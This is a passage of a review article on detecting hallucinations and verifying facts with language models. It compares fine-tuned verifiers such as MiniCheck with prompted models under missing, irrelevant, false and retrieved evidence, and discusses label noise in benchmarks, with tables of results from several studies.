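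The researchers combined the two kinds of signal in two ways. One method averages the scores of a verifier and an internal method with equal weight. In the other, a pipeline, the prompted verifier first decides whether the passages support the answer, contradict it or leave it unsettled. The pipeline accepts a verdict of support or contradiction, and otherwise uses LNPE. The table gives the average AUROC over the six sets.

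| Method | Llama's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted verifier | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| LNPE | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Prompted verifier and LNPE, averaged | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| BERT and LNPE, averaged | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Pipeline | 0.79 | 0.73 |

A combined method had the highest AUROC in ten of the twelve cases, though the best combination varied. The gains are large for such simple methods, but Su and colleagues overstate them when they write that combined methods consistently beat every individual method. For Qwen's answers, individual internal methods were best on PopQA and on the 2Wiki comparison questions, and the pipeline was no better than chance on the bridge questions.

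The pipeline's result on PopQA supports the suspicion about the prompt. For Llama's answers, the pipeline reached 0.81, far above both the prompted verifier (0.49) and LNPE (0.59). The main change was that the verifier could report a lack of evidence separately from a contradiction. A prompted verifier with that option might have trailed BERT by much less, or not at all. None of the hybrids combines BERT with the prompted model, so it is unknown whether a fine-tuned and a zero-shot verifier would correct each other's errors.

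### Real conversations

UniFact uses live model output, but its questions come from research datasets and have short factual answers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They selected 400 English conversations with two exchanges each, labelled the 800 responses by hand and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4 per cent). The rate was 60 per cent for questions about mathematics and numbers, so the base rate depends on what users ask, even within one service.

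Six open models then judged the responses zero-shot and without evidence. Here "hallucinated" is the positive class.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 |

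Four of the six models scored close to or below an F1 of 47.8, the score from flagging every response. The best, Qwen3 32B, caught 162 of the 251 hallucinations and raised about 94 false alarms among the 549 sound responses. Recall ranged from 28 to 72 per cent under the same instructions, which again shows how much general models differ in how readily they accept a statement. Size did not predict recall, since the largest model caught fewer hallucinations than four of the smaller ones. Majority votes among three or five models did not beat the best single model on F1, because the models often made the same mistakes.

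Disagreement among the annotators limits how high a detector could score. The three annotators had a Fleiss kappa of 0.59 on the 200 conversations they all labelled, lower than FEVER's 0.68. When the researchers scored the annotators against each other, the average F1 was 73.8, about 10 points above the best model's.

The definition of hallucination is also wider than in the other studies. A third of the cases are responses that conflict with the user's request, such as a general description of amphetamines in reply to a question about how to make them. That response could pass a sentence-by-sentence check against Wikipedia. Either kind of evidence-based verifier would need the user's question as well as the response to catch such cases, and FEVER contains none.

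Ren and colleagues found that open models of up to 70 billion parameters missed at least a quarter of the hallucinations in ordinary conversations. The models had nothing to check the responses against, and the study tested no fine-tuned verifier, so its results do not show which kind of detector is better.

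## What happens when the evidence is missing, wrong or irrelevant

A detector can reach a wrong verdict because its verifier misreads the evidence or because the search missed the right passage. Accuracy on retrieved passages does not separate these faults, so the generalisation gaps measured so far may reflect both. Several research groups therefore kept the verifier fixed and changed only its evidence, by removing it, replacing it with gold evidence, mixing in irrelevant text or falsifying it.

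### Labels that the claim gives away

In a claim-only test, the verifier sees the claim without any evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims alone. It chose the right label from three options for 61.7 per cent of the claims, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which used evidence, was only 8 points ahead.

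To find the clues BERT might be using, the researchers scored every pair of adjacent words w for its association with a label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Local mutual information is high for word pairs that are common and strongly tied to one label. The top pair for refuted claims was "did not". In the training data, 83 per cent of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although only about 20 per cent of all claims were refuted. "Failed to", "refused to" and "unable to" predicted refutation almost as well. These pairs also predict labels in the development set, because annotators wrote both sets in the same way.

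BERT might also have learned some of the answers during pretraining. To estimate the effect, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent with pretrained word vectors and 54.1 per cent with random ones, so they concluded that world knowledge was not the main source of claim-only accuracy. That conclusion may not hold for large language models, which store far more facts than word vectors do.

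The researchers then built a symmetric test set, in which a classifier can't predict the label from the wording of the claim alone. They took 239 FEVER claims with their evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each. For example, one FEVER claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supports this. The new claim is that he is an American actor, and the new evidence supports that. Swapping the evidence produces two refuted pairs, so each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted.

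Three FEVER-trained classifiers did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. BERT fell from 86.2 to 58.3 per cent, and the competition system from 81.8 to 58.7 per cent. The classifiers did use the evidence, but the claim's wording often outweighed it. The scores leave out the original pair in each group of four, so a classifier that judged by the claim alone, and was right about the original pair, would be right about only one of the other three. It would score about 33 per cent, not 50. Some of the new evidence is also false in the real world, so memorised facts could have misled the models too.

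Several changes to training reduce this reliance on wording but also lower accuracy on FEVER. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose labels go against their wording, such as supported claims that contain "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy by 3.3 points on the new pairs and lowered it by 1.6 on FEVER. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained BERT to make up for the errors of a much weaker model, which raised its symmetric score from 55.1 to 60.0 per cent and lowered its FEVER score by 3.6 points.

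Training on symmetric examples worked better, and a few hundred of them can correct much of the reliance on wording. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained a FEVER-trained BERT further on about 700 of them. Its accuracy on a larger version of the symmetric set rose from 74.8 to 87.1 per cent, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9 to 78.8 per cent, partly because the new examples had only two of FEVER's three labels. They then added a penalty for changing the weights that matter most for FEVER, which limited the FEVER loss to 4.7 points and still gave 85.1 per cent on the symmetric set.

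### Shortcuts and memory

Guan and colleagues ran the claim-only test on both kinds of verifier, using two labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent without evidence and, in brackets, the percentage points gained by adding ten retrieved passages.

| Verifier | FEVER | BoolQ-FV | FM2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FiD, 780M, fine-tuned | 77.3 (+17.3) | 64.6 (+18.1) | 59.4 (+17.6) |
| FLAN-T5, 11B, zero-shot | 74.4 (+19.4) | 56.0 (+29.5) | 59.5 (+22.5) |
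| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 73.8 (+17.9) | 65.6 (+16.1) | 57.3 (+20.2) |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 82.0 (+10.8) | 73.1 (+14.2) | 66.7 (+12.4) |
| Most common label | 51.7 | 70.6 | 50.7 |

All four verifiers do far better than chance on FEVER, but for different reasons. FiD trained on FEVER's labels, so it can use clues such as "did not", and it may also draw on facts from its earlier training. The zero-shot models didn't train on those labels, so their scores probably come mostly from memorised facts, and partly from how plausible a claim sounds. For example, the claim that a film star is incapable of being an actor looks false without any search. FiD's 77.3 per cent therefore can't be attributed to shortcuts alone, or ChatGPT's 82.0 per cent to memory alone.

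The other datasets only partly separate the effect of verbal clues from that of recalled facts. FM2 has fewer verbal clues than FEVER, and FiD's claim-only accuracy is 18 points lower on FM2. But FLAN-T5's accuracy also drops, by 15 points, even though it never learned FEVER's clues, so FM2's facts are probably also harder to recall. On BoolQ-FV, only ChatGPT did better than always answering "factual".

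Models are poor at checking their own output from memory. Guan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 233 statements from its own answers to real-world prompts. Without evidence, its AUROC was 50.5 per cent, no better than guessing. If a gap in its training led it to make a false statement, the same gap would probably lead it to accept that statement. Ten passages from a web crawl raised its AUROC only to 59.4 per cent, while FLAN-T5 reached 68.1 per cent with the same passages.

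### Gold, irrelevant and false passages

Guan and colleagues also varied the evidence given to the two strongest zero-shot verifiers. They had ChatGPT write false passages by reversing each true claim and paraphrasing each false one, so the false passage always pointed to the wrong verdict. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Evidence | FEVER, FLAN-T5 | FEVER, ChatGPT | FM2, FLAN-T5 | FM2, ChatGPT |
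|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Gold passage | 93.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Gold among random, ten in all | 92.6 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| Ten passages from BM25 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| Ten passages from Contriever | 93.8 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 79.1 |
| One false passage | 9.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| One false and one gold passage | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.9 | 43.7 |

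On FEVER, FLAN-T5 did as well with passages retrieved by Contriever as with gold evidence. On FM2, using Contriever's passages instead of gold evidence lowered FLAN-T5's score by 5.3 points and ChatGPT's by 9.4. Switching the retriever from Contriever to BM25 had a larger effect, lowering FLAN-T5's score on FM2 by another 12.9 points. FLAN-T5's lead over the in-domain FiD on that dataset was only 5 points.

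Giving the models random passages was worse than giving them none. ChatGPT lost 20.5 points on FEVER, probably because it was prompted to judge based on the given facts, and irrelevant facts don't support any claim. Adding random passages to the gold passage did less harm, though ChatGPT still lost 5.0 points on FM2 and FLAN-T5 lost 1.5. ChatGPT also gained less from long lists of passages. On FM2, the correlation between its judgements and the true labels peaked at five passages and then declined slightly, while FLAN-T5's kept rising up to ten. Guan and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5's training data contained many noisy inputs, from which it may have learned to ignore irrelevant text.

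Evidence can help a model rank claims even when it lowers the model's accuracy. On FEVER, Alpaca, the small instruction-tuned model that failed in the main comparison, was 74.9 per cent accurate without evidence and 52.1 per cent accurate with gold evidence, but its AUROC rose from 80.5 to 86.4 per cent. Its accuracy fell because the evidence pushed most of its scores to one side of the threshold.

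### Trusting the evidence or trusting memory

A verifier that always followed its evidence would score zero if each claim came with one false passage. FLAN-T5 scored 9.4 per cent on FEVER, so it followed the false passage for 90.6 per cent of claims, while ChatGPT followed it for 76.0 per cent. ChatGPT had judged 82.0 per cent of the claims correctly from memory, so the false passage changed its verdict from right to wrong for at least 58 per cent of all the claims.

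Whether a model fails when it trusts its memory over the evidence depends on whether the task is to check faithfulness or factuality. *FIDES* (2026), a study of question answering, tests faithfulness by editing a passage to contradict a fact the model has memorised. It counts the memorised answer as an error. Guan and colleagues count the same behaviour as a success because they test factuality.

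Knowledge memorized in training helps a verifier reject false documents but is a handicap when the facts have since changed. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won in July 2019. A verifier that relied on older training data over an updated Wikipedia page would still accept the claim.

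When passages conflict, a verifier can choose between them only by relying on memory or some sign of their reliability. Neither model did well when given one false and one gold passage. On FM2, verdicts matched the false passage more often than not, perhaps because its wording was so close to the claim's. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial passages may differ from natural ones. They also note that false evidence is rare on Wikipedia but much more common on the open web.

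Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, used longer documents and subtler changes. The gold evidence was the article in which professional fact-checkers had examined the claim, minus any sentence that revealed their verdict. Shah then altered important details in the sentences most similar to the claim, deleted sentences, or replaced some with unrelated ones. With intact English articles, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict, "refuted", for 80.0 per cent of claims. Deleting 40 per cent of the most relevant sentences reduced this to 55.8 per cent, and altering the same share reduced it to 22.1 per cent. Altering 70 per cent reduced it to 16.8 per cent.

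These figures measure how often the model stopped answering "refuted", not how often it accepted a false claim. Shah's scoring also counts a change to "not enough evidence" as an error, but a detector would still flag the claim. Some edits may have removed the contradiction between the article and the claim, in which case a faithful verifier should change its verdict.

Guan and colleagues did not test FiD with gold, random or false passages, so it is unknown whether FiD is easier to mislead than a zero-shot model. Research on question answering gives some indication. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models that generate answers from retrieved passages rely heavily on them, especially with a good retriever. The models' memory still had a significant influence when only some of the passages contained a substituted answer, and most of that memory came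 from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. If the same is true of verification, FiD's memory would consist largely of what it learned from FEVER, including the shortcuts. *Why So Gullible?* (2023) gives FiD and GPT-3.5 the same number of documents, some of them conflicting. This design could show which type of model is easier to mislead in verification, but the paper uses it for question answering.

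### When the search finds the wrong passages

Real searches more often return passages on the right subject that do not settle the claim than falsehoods or random text. This is especially common with numerical claims. Guan and colleagues' search found less of the evidence for quantities than for people, possibly because numbers appear in many more passages than names do. Three quarters of the people in their sample appear in fewer than 420 Wikipedia passages each. For cardinal numbers, that threshold is about 3.6 million, so including a number does little to narrow a search.

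One claim in the study wrongly names the United States as the first Allied nation to reach Berlin. Because of this error, the search returned a passage about an American armoured division, and ChatGPT accepted the claim. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page about the race to Berlin, the language models judged the claim correctly.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested how retrieval errors affect both kinds of verifier. Their test set has 1,752 health claims from five sources, each labelled supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The fine-tuned verifiers were small biomedical encoders, and the prompted ones were general language models that gave only a label. Both kinds received the claim alone, with abstracts retrieved from the medical database PubMed, or with gold evidence. The table gives average macro-F1 in per cent.

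| Verifier | Claim only | Retrieved abstracts | Gold evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned encoders | 54.7 | 38.6 | 69.2 |
| Prompted language models | 33.1 | 34.3 | 64.8 |

The encoders led by 21.6 points when given claims alone and by 4.4 points when given gold evidence. Most of the larger lead therefore came from patterns in the claims, which matter less once a verifier has the right evidence. Even the smaller lead may be inflated, because 588 of the test claims have exactly the same gold evidence as claims outside the test set.

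Retrieved abstracts lowered the encoders' score by 16 points and barely changed the prompted models' score. The prompted models' score could not fall much, since their claim-only score was close to guessing. An encoder trained on clean evidence would not have learned to ignore irrelevant abstracts, which could explain part of its drop.

The effect of retrieval varied widely with the source of the claims. On PubMedQA, whose claims come from medical abstracts, retrieval raised the prompted models' macro-F1 from 11.8 to 50.2 per cent. The search found the original abstract among its top ten results for 89.5 per cent of these claims. For PubHealth, which includes claims from news reports, it did so for only 4.8 per cent, and macro-F1 fell from 25.7 to 22.4 per cent. PubMed is reliable, but it often lacks the evidence needed to check a news story.

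### Four datasets with one procedure

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval and verification across four datasets. AVeriTeC pairs claims from fact-checking websites with evidence from the open web. SciFact pairs claims by experts with scientific abstracts. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages, and ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 abstracts.

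The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two Llama 3.1 models without evidence and with passages from BM25. The "gold gain" is how many points accuracy rose when gold evidence replaced retrieved passages. Those passages came from TF-IDF, a different word-matching search, so adding the gain to the BM25 score gives only a rough estimate of accuracy with gold evidence.

| Dataset | 8B, claim only | 8B, retrieved | 8B, gold gain | 70B, claim only | 70B, retrieved | 70B, gold gain |
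|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0 | 52.6 | +16 | 64.0 | 70.8 | +14 |
| SciFact | 46.0 | 46.3 | +19 | 47.0 | 47.3 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6 | 28.2 | +14 | 53.9 | 34.5 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0 | 42.9 | +20 | 24.0 | 44.2 | +22 |

Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points in every case, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On ClimateCheck, retrieved passages made the 70B model 19.4 points less accurate than with no evidence. BM25's top five results there contained only 6 per cent of the relevant abstracts, because a post that begins "LOL the ice caps are disappearing" shares few words with a scientific abstract.

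But retrieval cannot be the whole problem on ClimateCheck. Adding the gold gain to the 70B model's retrieved score gives about 50 per cent, still below its claim-only score of 53.9. The smaller model shows the same pattern, with about 42 per cent compared with 52.6. Even with the right abstracts, these models seem to have had trouble connecting informal posts with scientific prose, which is a fault in the verifier. (Errors in the labels add some uncertainty, and the researchers treat differences of less than about 5 points as unreliable.)

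On ClimateCheck, the study's fine-tuned models, Longformer and DistilRoBERTa, saw only the text of the claim and had trained on the dataset's own training data. Their scores are therefore in-domain claim-only results, like those of Schuster and colleagues' BERT on FEVER. Both models were about 62 per cent accurate, far ahead of Llama 70B with retrieved evidence. They also beat SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, two leading competition systems that use evidence, which scored 37 and 40 per cent. A simple logistic regression on word frequencies reached 60.2 per cent, which shows that many labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims. These results provide no evidence that fine-tuning on claims with evidence transfers to new domains.

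SANCTUARY is a better example of an evidence-based system in a new domain. Its accuracy fell from 70.2 per cent on SciFact to 37.0 per cent on ClimateCheck. The share of relevant documents in its top five results also fell, from 65 to 12 per cent, so its search probably caused much of the loss. The study gives no gold-evidence results for SANCTUARY, so the size of this effect is unclear.

A stronger verifier, Claude Opus 4.8, was still less accurate with retrieved passages than with no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues used a single prompt and varied only the evidence. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, the model was 81.0 per cent accurate without evidence, 38.1 per cent with retrieved passages and 87.3 per cent with gold evidence. Many of the claims come from published fact-checks, so its training data may have covered them. It may also have answered "not enough evidence" when the passages did not settle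 a claim, which would be correct for a faithfulness check. Letting the model request a second search raised its accuracy with retrieved passages to 47.6 per cent. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, the differences were much smaller (69.1, 60.0 and 70.9 per cent, in the same order), and a second search did not help.

### How much of the gap comes from retrieval

A fall in a verifier's accuracy between two datasets can be divided into two parts: the fall that remains when the verifier has gold evidence on both, and the additional loss from retrieval on the harder dataset. The table shows these two parts for the fall from FEVER to FM2 in Guan and colleagues' results.

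| Verifier | Total fall | Fall with gold evidence | Additional loss from retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 11.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| ChatGPT | 13.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

About half of the fall therefore comes from retrieval. This split is approximate, because a verifier that ignores irrelevant passages well loses less from a poor search. Distraction by such passages could account for up to 5.0 points of ChatGPT's retrieval loss on FM2, judging by its result with gold and random passages mixed.

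FiD has no gold-evidence results, but its transfer results give some indication of how much retrieval errors matter. When trained on FEVER, it scores 24.6 points lower on FM2 than on FEVER. A copy trained on FM2 recovers 7.0 of those points. Both copies used the same search, so the quality of the passages cannot explain the 7.0-point difference, though the FM2 copy may have benefited from practice with poor passages. The other 17.6 points reflect both retrieval errors and the greater difficulty of FM2's claims.

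Retrieval quality seems to matter less for text written by language models, at least when Wikipedia covers the subject. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised FLAN-T5's AUROC from 93.1 to 96.0 per cent on completed sentences and from 88.0 to 90.7 per cent on paragraph sentences. Without evidence, the figures were 77.1 and 70.9 per cent, so the search supplied most of the benefit of gold evidence. FiD used the same search as FLAN-T5 but passed far more of the paragraph sentences, so most of that difference must come from the verifier, including its threshold and lack of context. A better search may improve a detector more than a new verifier would on the open web or in a large scientific collection, where gold evidence added 11 to 49 points in Usmanova and colleagues' tests.

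## Broadly trained small verifiers against prompted frontier models

The fine-tuned verifiers that lost the most accuracy on new data had usually learned from a single source of claims, such as FEVER. The loss could come from fine-tuning itself or from the narrow training data. Broadly trained verifiers, which are small models fine-tuned on varied or synthetic examples to work across domains, help separate the two explanations. If fine-tuning were the problem, they would also do badly on new data.

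The best-known example is MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a model with 770 million parameters. Like the other verifiers in this section, it tests faithfulness by judging whether a document supports a claim.

### How MiniCheck learned from generated examples

Tang and colleagues wanted training examples as difficult as the errors language models make. A generated sentence often combines several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the document. According to one summary they discuss, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour.

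Existing datasets contain few such cases and human labels are expensive, so the researchers had language models write the examples. Their first method starts with a claim written by a person. An invented example is "Ana Ruiz, who trained in Kenya, won the race."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts: Ruiz trained in Kenya, and Ruiz won the race.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the second fact, they might be "The runner in the red vest finished first" and "Only Ruiz wore a red vest."
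3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all four sentences but does not state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the one about Ruiz's vest. The claim is now unsupported, although most of the document still fits it. GPT-4 checks that the remaining information does not establish the missing fact in some other way.
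5. A program pairs the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts. The second document supports "Ruiz trained in Kenya" but not "Ruiz won the race."

The second method starts with documents written by people, because generated ones may differ from the documents a verifier will check in practice. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time and check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may repeat some of the information in different words.

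With both methods, the same claim can be supported by one document and unsupported by another. A model therefore can't learn much from the claim's wording alone, a shortcut that FEVER allows.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of human-written text pairs that test whether one text follows from the other. They fine-tuned three models, and the best started from the same FLAN-T5 model that Guan and colleagues had turned into Fusion-in-Decoder.

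### Accuracy close to GPT-4's in 2024

To test verifiers, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Most of the claims are sentences from language models' summaries of news and dialogue or from their answers to questions. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The benchmark averages this score over the datasets, and verifiers may not adjust their thresholds for each one.

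The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent and the cost of checking the 13,000 test claims.

| Verifier | Parameters | Fine-tuning examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | undisclosed | none | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 770M | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus, zero-shot | undisclosed | none | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore | 355M | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
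| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | undisclosed | none | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| FLAN-T5 trained on ANLI | 770M | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| T5 trained on entailment data | 11B | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $7.39 |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 for less than a 400th of the cost, and it beat the FLAN-T5 model trained only on ANLI by 13.3 points. These two smaller models have the same size and starting point but different training data, so fine-tuning itself cannot explain the ANLI model's weaker result. Text length may explain part of the gap. ANLI texts average 54 words, according to *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (Agarwal, 2024), while MiniCheck's synthetic documents average 164 to 189 words and many benchmark documents are longer still. Tang and colleagues did not test FLAN-T5 without fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether training on ANLI made it worse or just failed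 to help.

Bespoke Labs, a training-data company, soon trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on ANLI and on synthetic examples from Llama 3.1 405B. By then the LLM-AggreFact benchmark had gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. The larger MiniCheck came first in the ranking that accompanied the benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of GPT-4.

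### What happened when researchers checked the labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in the labels before comparing the larger MiniCheck with twelve general models. They took claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from SciFact, Hover and CoverBench, a collection of difficult claims whose evidence includes financial tables and structured data. They removed claims that a language model judged impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 claims.

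Four language models then judged each claim. If at least one disagreed with the human label, three automatic judges assessed its reasoning, and the claim went to two human annotators only if all three approved. The annotators examined 344 claims. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous claims, together about 16 per cent of the set. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. Seo and colleagues warn that the 16 per cent applies only to their filtered and balanced sample, not to the full datasets.

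They corrected the wrong labels and set the ambiguous claims aside. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent for seven of the nine verifiers they ranked, all zero-shot except MiniCheck.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Change in rank |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
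| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6th, unchanged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9th, unchanged |

MiniCheck's score rose by 7.8 points, the smallest increase of the nine models. It fell to fifth place, but only 1.7 points separate the models ranked third to sixth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 lead MiniCheck by larger margins of 4.8 and 4.2 points.

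The cleaning method probably favoured the general models. Annotators saw a claim only if at least one of four language models had classified it differently from its label, so they could not find errors that all four models shared with the original annotators. Corrections could only move labels towards a language model's classification. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but other language models are likely to classify many claims the same way.

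The same selection may explain why MiniCheck had the highest macro-F1 on the ambiguous claims, 30.9 against the original labels, while o1 scored 9.4, less than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Every claim in this group was included because a language model had disagreed with its label, so low scores for language models are to be expected. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

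Most of the doubtful labels were "unsupported". Cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims from 869 to 693 and slightly increased the number of supported ones. The change was largest in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, where only 21 of the sample's 47 unsupported claims remained. A strict verifier may therefore score well on the original benchmark partly because it rejects claims that the documents support.

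Strong verifiers often disagree even when the labels are clean. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) warned about unreliable factuality metrics, which prompted Seo and colleagues to measure agreement between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models gave the same verdict on 85.3 per cent of the clean claims and 69.2 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Replacing one model with the other would barely change the overall score but would change about one in seven verdicts on the clean claims.

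### The gap in multi-step reasoning

MiniCheck is weak mainly on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The next table gives macro-F1 on the cleaned data. The last column also includes SciFact, on which MiniCheck and few-shot o1 both scored about 90 per cent or more.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1, few-shot | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 | 88.7 |
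| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 88.1 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| o1, zero-shot | 85.4 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 87.1 | 84.3 | 67.9 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 63.7 | 67.8 | 60.1 | 67.2 |

(In their main text, Seo and colleagues give CoverBench scores of 59.3 for MiniCheck and 75.1 for few-shot o1. The figures above come from their detailed results, which fit the overall scores better.)

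MiniCheck did slightly better than zero-shot o1 on the LLM-AggreFact claims. It trailed o1 by 8 points on Hover's multi-page claims and by 22 points on CoverBench, where it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size not trained as a verifier. MiniCheck's training examples require combining sentences, but only within a short document of ordinary prose.

To see whether better training data would help, Seo and colleagues generated claims that need longer chains of facts to verify. A language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, generates a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For example, it takes the fact that computers execute programs from the article on computers, generates the question of what a program is, and answers it from the article on computer programs. After several rounds, the model combines the facts into one claim and keeps all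 the articles as evidence. To make a claim unsupported, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail.

ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. It scored 7.5 points higher on CoverBench and 5.4 points higher on Hover than the same model trained only on ANLI, and was almost unchanged on LLM-AggreFact. The gain on CoverBench is better evidence of generalisation than the gain on Hover, because Hover's claims, like those in the synthetic training examples, link facts from Wikipedia. ClearCheck was still 14 points behind zero-shot o1 on CoverBench. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict made no difference to its overall score.

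The version trained only on ANLI had an overall macro-F1 of 81.1, about the same as MiniCheck's, so training on a single dataset does not always produce a weak verifier. Llama 3.1 8B is much larger and newer than the FLAN-T5 that did badly after ANLI training, and here it also learned from reasoning written by Llama 3.1 405B. ANLI is also unusually demanding. As Agarwal explains, its annotators had to write examples that the best models of the time got wrong, which leaves less room for simple shortcuts than FEVER does.

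### Few-shot prompting as a third option

A few-shot verifier has the highest score in the table. Seo and colleagues put nine labelled examples with explanations in the prompt, three each for "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". The examples came from ANLI and the synthetic data, not from the test datasets. Adding them raised the score of every general model but one. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 per cent, o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9.

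Few-shot prompting, like fine-tuning, uses labelled examples to show where the line between supported and unsupported claims lies, which is hard to put into a general instruction. Like zero-shot prompting, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer needs only a few examples and can replace them at any time. The model also keeps the reasoning ability that small verifiers lack. However, the examples make every request longer, and nine of them can't cover as many cases as the thousands used in fine-tuning.

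The examples seem mainly to teach the model how strict to be. Zero-shot o1 accepted about 86 per cent of the ambiguous claims. With examples it accepted about 60 per cent, close to MiniCheck's 56 per cent. This may be why few-shot o1 gained 5.5 points on LLM-AggreFact but lost 3.4 on CoverBench, where understanding the evidence is probably harder than deciding how strict to be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have been the exception among the general models, as its scores fell on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact and hardly changed on the other two sets.

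The choice of examples mattered little. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o's score stayed between 86.4 and 87.4 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's between 85.3 and 85.9. But few-shot examples made FLAN-T5 worse in Guan and colleagues' study and GPT-5.4-mini worse in Ivanov and colleagues', so a developer has to test the prompt with and without them.

### A small verifier trained by reinforcement learning

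Later work has narrowed the gap in reasoning further. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages to give a verdict and explain it. In the first stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for labelled claims. The researchers discarded examples that had a wrong verdict, had an explanation that did not make the correct label more likely, or did not help with a varied set of other claims. They fine-tuned the small model on the rest.

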